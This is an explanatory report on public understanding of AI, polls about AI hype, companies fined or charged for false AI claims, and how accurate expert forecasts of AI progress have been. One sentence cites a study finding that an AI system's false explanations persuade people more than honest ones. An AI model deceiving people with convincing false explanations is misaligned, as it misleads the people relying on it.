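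Education may matter more than use. Megan Schumann reports for Rutgers that, in the project's 2024 survey of nearly 4,800 people, those with more income and education knew more about AI and also used and trusted it more. Tully and colleagues instead found that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Both findings could be right, since educated people are more likely to have jobs that involve AI, whatever they think of it. In 2026, 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use AI.

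None of this shows whether people can spot hype. Someone who knows many facts about AI may still miss a change of harness, and it may take little knowledge of AI to notice that a company has tested its own product.

### What people think a chatbot does

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses published data from an August 2025 poll that asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, ran the poll with Tavern Research. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question.

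| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

The second answer is correct, and 28% chose it, close to the 25% that guessing among four options would produce. But nearly half chose the same wrong answer, the database, so people weren't guessing at random. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% the database. The results are similar to those for GLAT's question about next-word prediction, which 27% of students answered correctly.

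Some of the wrong answers are partly true. Many chatbots now search the web, so someone who has watched one find and quote a page has reason to think it looks things up. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 23% said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. People do write example answers for the later fine-tuning stage.

Mishra suspects that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much, because they think the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but the poll didn't measure whether those people accept more wrong answers. The same belief could also make people too sceptical. Someone who thinks a chatbot can only retrieve stored answers would have reason to reject any report that one has proved a new theorem, even if the proof is public and correct.

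About half the respondents (51%) knew what "hallucination" means for an AI system. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI makes things up. The data don't establish this, since a person may have caught a chatbot inventing a book without having heard the technical word.

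People also mean different things by "AI". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 29% first think of chatbots, 8% of robots and science fiction, and 7% of images and videos. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Eighteen percent of all adults, or more than a third of chatbot users, were very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots.

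### Polls on whether AI is overhyped

In July 2026 a technology news site published *96% of Americans says they’ve tried AI; 51% say it’s overhyped* (Sellers, 2026). The article does not identify the pollster, sample or question outside its paywall, so most readers had only the headline figures.

The headline's other figure, that 96% have tried AI, is much higher than other polls found. Rutgers found in the same month that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% had used AI. The poll with the 96% figure either used a much broader definition of AI or had an unusual sample. If the sample was unusual, the 51% may not describe Americans in general.

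Other polls produce very different figures, depending on what people could say.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, July 2026 | AI is overhyped | 51% |
| Talker Research, March 2026 | AI has only partly lived up to what people said it could do | 48% |
| Statista, August 2026 | Not convinced that AI is as good as people say | 28% |
| TIPP, October 2025 | AI is overhyped and won't live up to its promises | 20% |
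| Talker Research, March 2026 | AI will never live up to expectations | 6% |

DC Journal reports the TIPP poll, in which 45% said that AI is dangerous and its risks are being downplayed, and 21% said that its benefits are worth the risks. Respondents could pick only one answer, so anyone who thought AI was both dangerous and overhyped had to choose between the two. *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S* (Richter, 2026) summarises the Statista survey, in which the percentages add up to well over 100, so people could evidently pick several answers.

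The Talker Research poll covered 2,000 people with internet access. Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI* reports the remaining answers, with 30% saying AI had completely lived up to what they were told and 17% saying it hadn't yet but might soon. Both "most Americans say AI has fallen short" and "nearly four in five say it has at least partly delivered" would be accurate descriptions of the result.

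Even a well-worded poll on hype would not measure how well people distinguish sound claims from overstated ones, because respondents give one verdict on all claims together. Suppose Anna and Ben both tell a pollster that AI is overhyped, and each then reads ten sound announcements and ten overstated ones. Anna believes nine of the sound ones and two of the overstated ones, which gives her a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.1. Ben believes one of each kind, so his d′ is zero.

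The opinion that AI is overhyped is also hard to mark right or wrong, because it depends on whose claims a person has in mind. Someone who has mostly seen advertisements for AI toothbrushes may be right that those products are overhyped. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many people could therefore believe, without contradiction, that companies promise too much and that their own expectations had been too low.

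Changes in opinion are also a poor measure of accuracy. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI became more negative in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of becoming more positive. The measured ability of the best systems kept rising over the same period, but people had many other reasons to view AI less favourably, including concerns about jobs and the way businesses use AI. Most respondents to the YouGov poll thought that companies were investing too much in AI, but someone could believe that and still accept every benchmark score the companies publish.

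### What the word "AI" does to trust

Experiments test the question more directly, because researchers can control how good an AI system is and what people know about it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to identify the contestant who was telling the truth. Alone, they did slightly better than chance. They could also get advice from AI systems of differing quality, but only some participants were told how well their system performed.

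When people were advised by a poor system and didn't know how well it performed, they relied on it too much and identified the truth-teller less often. When they knew its real performance, they relied on it less and their accuracy no longer suffered. Disclosing the performance of a good system made no difference, because it was about as good as people had assumed.

The researchers also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do. They attribute the excessive reliance entirely to the gap between those expectations and the poor adviser's performance. So in this task, just learning that the advice came from an AI had much the same effect as an unsupported claim that the AI was good.

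Encouragingly, non-experts could correct the mistake without learning how AI works. They needed only an accurate figure for the task at hand. Buyers rarely have such a figure, and company announcements usually give one for a different task, chosen by the company.

People who think an AI system is very capable may still not want to buy it or let it handle their savings. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions with or without the words "artificial intelligence". Including the words reduced trust and willingness to buy, particularly for products that people saw as risky. Tully and colleagues found the reverse pattern in their studies, where participants with low AI literacy wanted AI more but didn't rate it as more capable.

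Neither kind of experiment measures whether people can tell overstated claims from sound ones. A label can make everyone a little more or less willing to buy without changing how well they distinguish between claims. To measure this, researchers would have to put the label on some products with useful AI and some without, and see whether people could tell them apart.

Consumer surveys don't test this either. Tom's Hardware reports that 65% of respondents to one survey wanted AI functions on at least one of their devices, rising to 82% of those aged 18 to 24, but this measures interest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a question from the polling company Ipsos on whether people know which types of products and services use AI. Knowing this would help a lot against false labels, but respondents rate their own knowledge and nobody checks their answers.

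### Companies that falsely claimed to use AI

"AI washing" means falsely claiming to use AI, or greatly exaggerating how much one uses it. Such claims are easier to classify than inflated benchmark scores, because investigators can examine what the company was doing.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over their claims about AI. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Delphia had told clients and regulators that it used machine learning on its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never done this. SEC examiners had raised the problem in 2021, but Delphia went on making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't substantiate the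 claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

The case of Nate, a shopping app that raised more than $40 million, involved much more money. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI could complete a purchase on almost any shopping site, with people stepping in only for rare exceptions. American prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers at a call centre in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on the manual work in 2022. The 6% in the Searchlight poll who thought that a person writes each chatbot answer were wrong about chatbots, but if the allegations are true, the same suspicion would have been correct about Nate.

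DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, tried the service in early 2023 and publicly questioned how much of it was automated. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

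In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate when tested on ordinary text.

These cases fooled retail investors, venture capitalists and consumers wanting cheap legal help, but they are weak evidence of how easily people are fooled in general. Suppose companies make 100 false claims about AI, and 20 of them convince anyone. If regulators catch 10 of those 20 and ignore the other 80, every known case will have fooled somebody, even though 80 of the 100 claims fooled nobody. The known cases also leave out successful frauds that nobody has uncovered. Because they include only false claims, they provide no hit rate, so no one can compute d′ from them.

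### Whether investors and journalists do better

The professional investors who backed Nate could ask for data that the public never sees, but they still failed to recognise its claims as overstated, so professional status doesn't guarantee sound judgement. A fair comparison with the public would also count the companies those investors turned down for making doubtful claims, but nobody publishes that list.

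Researchers can also measure how a company's share price moves when it announces something. The best-known study of this type, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined companies that changed to an internet-style name during the internet boom. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet.

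If investors had been good at telling real internet companies from the rest, the real ones should have gained more from an internet name, or perhaps less, since investors already knew about their business. Instead, investors seem to have become less demanding of both groups when they took such names. This happened during a famous bubble and involved mostly small companies, so it is only suggestive about AI. An equivalent AI study would compare how share prices reacted to AI claims from companies that later proved to have real AI products and from companies that didn't. A study of exposed frauds alone would leave out the sound claims.

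A share price also combines the judgements of professionals and amateurs, and traders may buy on a claim they don't believe if they expect others to. So even a large price reaction is uncertain evidence of what investors believed.

Journalists have a mixed record. Reporters at The Information uncovered Nate's use of manual labour almost three years before prosecutors brought charges. But on launch day, TNW missed the change of harness behind Astra's 99.9% result. Buntz reported the change, which took hardly any knowledge of machine learning to spot.

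### Which cues are worth using

A cue helps people tell sound claims from overstated ones only if it is more common among the sound ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone independent has confirmed half of all sound claims and a tenth of overstated ones. For a reader who starts at even odds, a confirmation raises the probability that a claim is sound to 83%, since confirmation is five times as common among sound claims. A lack of confirmation lowers the probability only to about 36%, because many sound claims haven't been checked yet. On launch day, when few outsiders have had access, a lack of confirmation is even weaker evidence.

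The source's reputation is often less useful. Good Morning America reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted companies developing AI only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best. This distrust may be reasonable, but the same few companies make most of the sound claims about leading AI systems and many of the overstated ones. Discounting everything they announce therefore makes people doubt both kinds of claim without helping them tell the two apart. Reputation would help more if people tracked individual sources, for example by noting which companies' test scores others can reproduce.

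A convincing explanation is a poor sign that a claim is sound. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that people found false explanations from an AI system more persuasive than honest ones. Writing style may also be a poor guide. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI-written health advice from human advice, cites earlier work in which about half the answers were wrong and people relied on misleading rules of thumb. Judging who wrote a text is a different task from judging a claim, but in both cases people who can't check the content have to rely on how it is presented.

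Trying the product can be very informative if the claim is about something a user can see. Anyone could have tested Workado's detector in an afternoon, with no technical knowledge, on 20 texts whose authors they knew. A detector that is right 98% of the time gets at least 18 right in over 99% of such tests, while one that is right 53% of the time does so in about one test in 2,000.

The same method would not have exposed Nate, because a customer who ordered shoes received them whether software or a worker in the Philippines had filled in the form. Delphia's clients could see their returns, but returns depend so much on the market that clients could infer almost nothing from them about how the adviser picked shares. Exposing either company required someone to look at its records. Knowing how AI works might not have helped much, since both companies described things that machine learning could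 plausibly do.

People also can't use a short trial to check claims about rare mistakes. A system that is right 95% of the time will get 20 tasks out of 20 right in 36% of trials, and one that is right 99% of the time will do so in 82%. The better system is therefore only about twice as likely to get a perfect result, though the worse one makes five times as many mistakes. People who have tried a product for a week may feel sure of it long before they have seen enough results to know how often it fails.

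## How accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

To forecast AI progress, even researchers who can evaluate a benchmark must guess about systems that nobody has built yet. The longest series of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024.

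### Asking researchers for a date

The best-known question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are also asked to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone uses them for it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A second question is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the researchers call full automation of labour.

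The dates below are the years by which the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave 2059 for the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues recalculated it as 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

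Nobody can check these dates yet, but how they have changed is evidence about their accuracy. A median date should move later as years pass without the event, unless forecasters see other signs that it is closer. Suppose someone thinks machine intelligence is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years, so the median is year 20. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the remaining possibilities run from year 10 to year 40, and the median moves to year 25. The date for tasks instead moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Researchers had apparently seen more progress than they expected, which is decent evidence that the earlier forecasts were too pessimistic about the pace.

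The surveys would be better evidence if the same people had answered each time. The only time anyone re-asked the same people was in a 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes. It included some of the 2016 respondents, and their date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, whereas dates in the later surveys moved earlier. A new group of researchers, answering a slightly different question in the 2019 survey, gave 2060.

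The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 is also odd because the expected dates for narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Both surveys asked about 32 of these tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the two surveys, seem to have changed researchers' view of the distant goal much more than their view of the steps towards it.

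At least one of those narrower forecasts may prove far too slow. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals by about 2045. OpenAI has since announced results on prime gaps with GPT-6 Astra. If mathematicians confirm the results and the model did most of the work, neither of which is settled yet, AI will have reached that milestone about 19 years before that date.

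The samples have weaknesses too. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias in the characteristics they could check, but people who find AI exciting or alarming may still be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

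Who answers the survey affects the predicted dates. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

### Tasks and occupations

In the latest survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task is 2042, and the date for every occupation is 2098, 56 years later. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks, and machines that could do all of them better and more cheaply could presumably do the job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations, while AI also does the AI research.

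Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. They assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain it. But the questions differ in more than one word. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimate when machines could take over the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last. Some may also read "occupation" as including physical work, or estimate when employers will have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to think only about what is feasible.

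The preceding questions seem a likely explanation, because someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will think of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. When respondents named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the most common type was computing and mathematics, which is roughly their own field. AI Impacts could easily test this explanation by asking half the sample about all occupations first.

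A smaller change of wording also makes a big difference to the forecasts. The researchers asked half the respondents in which year the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so the researchers weight the two equally.

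The researchers then combine thousands of answers into one date by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average crosses 50%. Averaging works poorly when people disagree completely. Suppose six out of ten respondents are sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2080, and the other four are sure that they never will. The average stays at 60% from 2080 onwards, so it never reaches 80%.

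Adamczewski (2024) re-analysed the 2023 survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that respondents' estimates of the chance that machines could do every occupation by the end of this century cluster near 0% and near 100%. With the original averaging method, the group's combined estimate reaches 80% in 2843.

Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used the median of people's curves instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. The same 2,778 people can therefore appear to expect human-level AI in 2047, 2073 or 2116, and an analyst could defend any of the three. He also found that news coverage used the date for tasks far more than the date for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earliest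 date.

He advises reporting how much the experts disagree instead of quoting a single year. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, so a statement like "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" suggests an agreement that doesn't exist. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer, because most of the quirks of wording stay the same. Since 2022, the forecast for tasks has moved 18 years earlier and the forecast for occupations 66 years earlier.

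### A tournament with results

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill or experience in forecasting. Researchers can only check whether this matters by asking questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The participants made forecasts and tried to persuade people with opposing views. In 2025, the institute reviewed the 38 questions that had resolved.

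Four of the 38 questions were about tests of AI. Three concerned MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. The Brier scores in the table are calculated from those probabilities, with each outcome treated as a yes or no.

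| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.584 | 0.819 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups did much worse, and both underestimated AI. The superforecasters were further off on all four.

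These four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would get all four wrong.

A single result, such as that of the Olympiad question, proves little about which group forecasts better. The experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, where lower is better, so the experts led by about 0.12. If no AI system had reached gold level, the experts would have scored 0.0074 and the superforecasters 0.0005, so the superforecasters would have led by only 0.007. They would need about 17 results like that to cancel the experts' lead from the one gold medal.

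Whether the experts' 8.6% was a better forecast than the superforecasters' 2.3% depends on how likely the event was at the time. The forecast closer to the true chance gets a better Brier score on average, so the experts' forecast was better if the true chance was above 5.45%, the midpoint between the two. One gold medal is too little evidence to establish whether the chance was 4% or 40%, but it does favour the experts somewhat. The event was 3.7 times as likely under their forecast as under the superforecasters' (8.6 divided by 2.3), so a reader who initially gave the two forecasts equal odds should now favour the experts' by nearly four to one.

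Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on some of the questions, but across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts of climate technology help to explain why. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts may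 have known something that the superforecasters didn't. Or experts may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and the more optimistic forecasts happened to be closer for AI.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and didn't outperform the trend rule.

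The rule of extending the trend deserves more attention in arguments about AI. Forecasters can apply it without a theory of intelligence or a view on whether language models understand anything, but they still have to choose which trend to extend and from what starting date. Progress on the MATH benchmark was slow before 2022, so someone who extended that trend might also have been surprised.

### A monthly panel

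The institute's monthly panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also surveys members of the public. Murphy and colleagues set it up because there was little systematic work on what these groups expect from AI and why. Panellists explain their forecasts so that the institute can later look at what the most accurate panellists believed.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score an AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than four years ahead of the median forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially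 underestimating progress.

The underestimate looks real, but it rests on very few problems. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that this section had only 15, so a score of 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was wrong by about three, on a set small enough for luck to matter. The organisers also replace the problems regularly, and the forecast question was about the highest score on any set, so one unusually easy set could produce a high result. Experts may have allowed too little for this.

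METR's time horizon provides a better test, since METR measures it on a much longer list of tasks. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left. The question asks for the longest horizon that any model has reached, so the final answer can't be lower than 3.1 hours unless METR revises its measurement.

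The same survey asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. This fits badly with the answer for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings

in a little over eight months, or one doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.23 doublings. At the same pace, that would happen in the autumn of 2027. To get to 2030, progress has to become much slower almost as soon as the first forecast ends. Some experts may have had a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of chips. Others probably answered the two questions separately and never compared them. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is closer to what their own short-term forecast implies.

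LEAP also has a question about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI divides into four tiers. The question covers only Tiers 1 to 3, so a score on Tier 4, the hardest, can't resolve it. A system that solved most of Tier 4 would very likely do well on the easier tiers, but someone would still have to test it on them before scoring the forecasts.

Panellists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact somewhat as results came in. The institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been more doubtful than the experts in the 2022 tournament, moved about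 twice as far. They now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do (2047 against 2050).

### Votes reported as probabilities

One of LEAP's best-known early results was wrong as first published. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, completes years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The original announcement said that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" scenario a 28% chance.

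The institute had actually asked the panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. The institute then corrected both the post and its report, according to updates on the forum page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose a rapid scenario that matches some of those claims.

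A made-up panellist shows how far apart the two numbers can be. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the rapid scenario will happen, in which case 80% of the panel would choose it. If it doesn't happen, she expects 20% of the panel to choose it anyway, because some people will be very impressed by whatever AI can do in 2030. Her expected share is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

so she answers 23% while thinking the scenario has a 5% chance. Another panellist could give the same answer because he expects a 23% chance of rapid progress and thinks that everyone will recognise it when it comes. The published data can't separate the two, so there is no way to recover the probabilities afterwards.

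The phrase "closest match" is also a problem. In 2030, a panellist might choose the rapid scenario even if AI had cured no diseases, because the other two scenarios were less accurate.

The institute had a reasonable motive for asking about votes, because someone has to decide whether AI "writes prize-worthy novels" and a panel vote is at least a clear rule. The 2022 tournament used a similar rule for its question about AGI by 2030, which resolves according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. (Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.) The 2026 question about AGI avoids half the problem by asking for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. This is a true probability that anyone can score once the panel has voted, but the event is still a vote. If experts become harder to impress as AI improves, AGI that meets the written definition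 could exist for years before most of the panel agreed that it did.

### Forecasts that were too fast

So far, when experts have been wrong about AI progress, they have mostly underestimated it. Some prominent people in the field have overestimated it, usually in predictions about jobs and products.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning work, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Nearly ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists.

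The part of Hinton's forecast about AI's capability has proved more accurate, since software now does well at many narrow tasks in reading medical images. His inference from capability to the demand for radiologists was much weaker. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading images and AI halves that time. Each scan then needs 25% less of a radiologist's work. If quicker and cheaper scans lead doctors to order a third more of them, the hospital needs exactly as many radiologists as before (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work.

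Company leaders have also predicted when AI would reach certain milestones. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve months.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge than Musk's because he didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all programmers' code, he clearly expected change too soon. In February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounted for roughly 4% of public code changes on GitHub. That estimate excludes other tools and code pasted from chatbots, so the total AI share must have been higher, but 90% would be very surprising. If he meant only code written at his own company, he may have been much closer.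 This ambiguity makes the forecast of little use to anyone deciding whether to hire programmers.

Some leaders avoid the problem by giving no date. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that billion-dollar companies with ten employees will appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested in an interview that companies of two or three people with AI would be worth a billion dollars within about two and a half years, Altman agreed and thought it could happen sooner. LEAP's experts forecast a stricter version, in which at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032 and 5% by the end of 2027. Because LEAP's threshold is ten times the valuation Altman discussed, he and the panel could both be right.

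Unlike survey answers, leaders' forecasts can also help a company raise money, which gives leaders a reason to promise fast progress, as the makers of expert systems had. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. The leaders' incentive is a good reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. But the median expert has underestimated progress on benchmark scores, so the truth may be closer to the leaders' forecasts than that discount suggests.

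*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is one of the few forecasts of rapid AI progress detailed enough to check. It describes month by month how AI could automate AI research and become vastly more capable than people by the end of 2027. In early 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

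If that pace continued, events would take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would happen after about 35 months, in early 2028. One prediction that proved too high was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025; the best models scored about 75% that summer. OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark suggests that flawed tests limited even a perfect programmer to about 84%, so the prediction might have failed however good the models became.

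Authors who grade themselves deserve some suspicion, but anyone can check the benchmark results. The larger limitation is that 2025 was easy to forecast, because the scenario's first months mostly extend existing trends. Its most dramatic claims depend on AI speeding up its own development in 2027, and being about two thirds right on pace in the first year is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

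### Test scores and effects in the world

Experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI's benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how quickly it would change jobs and industries. For example, machine-learning researchers predicted that AI would save experienced programmers a lot of time in METR's trial, but the trial did not find a large saving. In climate technology, experts also expected far more carbon capture than anyone built, which suggests that this kind of overestimate isn't unique to AI.

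A plausible reason for the difference is that forecasters who think mainly about the model tend to leave out the steps needed to put it to use. A laboratory that wants a higher score can train a better model and rerun the test as soon as training ends. But before that model changes how a hospital works, the hospital has to buy it, connect it to its records, satisfy regulators and insurers, and reorganise people's work, and a delay at any step holds up the rest.

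These forecasts were selected in different ways, though. The institute chose its benchmark questions in 2022, before anyone knew the results. Hinton's and Musk's predictions are famous because they failed, and a search for well-known forecasts about jobs will find few that were dull and correct. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress when models have seen the answers in training, so some of the experts' apparent pessimism may have been an accurate judgement of what the models could do.

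Most of LEAP's forecasts about AI's effects are still open. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the world's largest data centres to reach a capacity of 92 gigawatts by then, up from 36 in 2024. At the 15 largest technology companies, experts expect people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires through 2040, roughly the same as now. The hiring forecast will be hard to interpret even if it proves correct, because panellists explained the low share of junior staff in incompatible ways. Some blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

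The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It includes the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. The same experts and superforecasters answered these and the benchmark questions at the same time, so comparing their accuracy on the two sets will be fairer than comparing famous quotations.

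## How lay forecasts compare, and what technical knowledge adds

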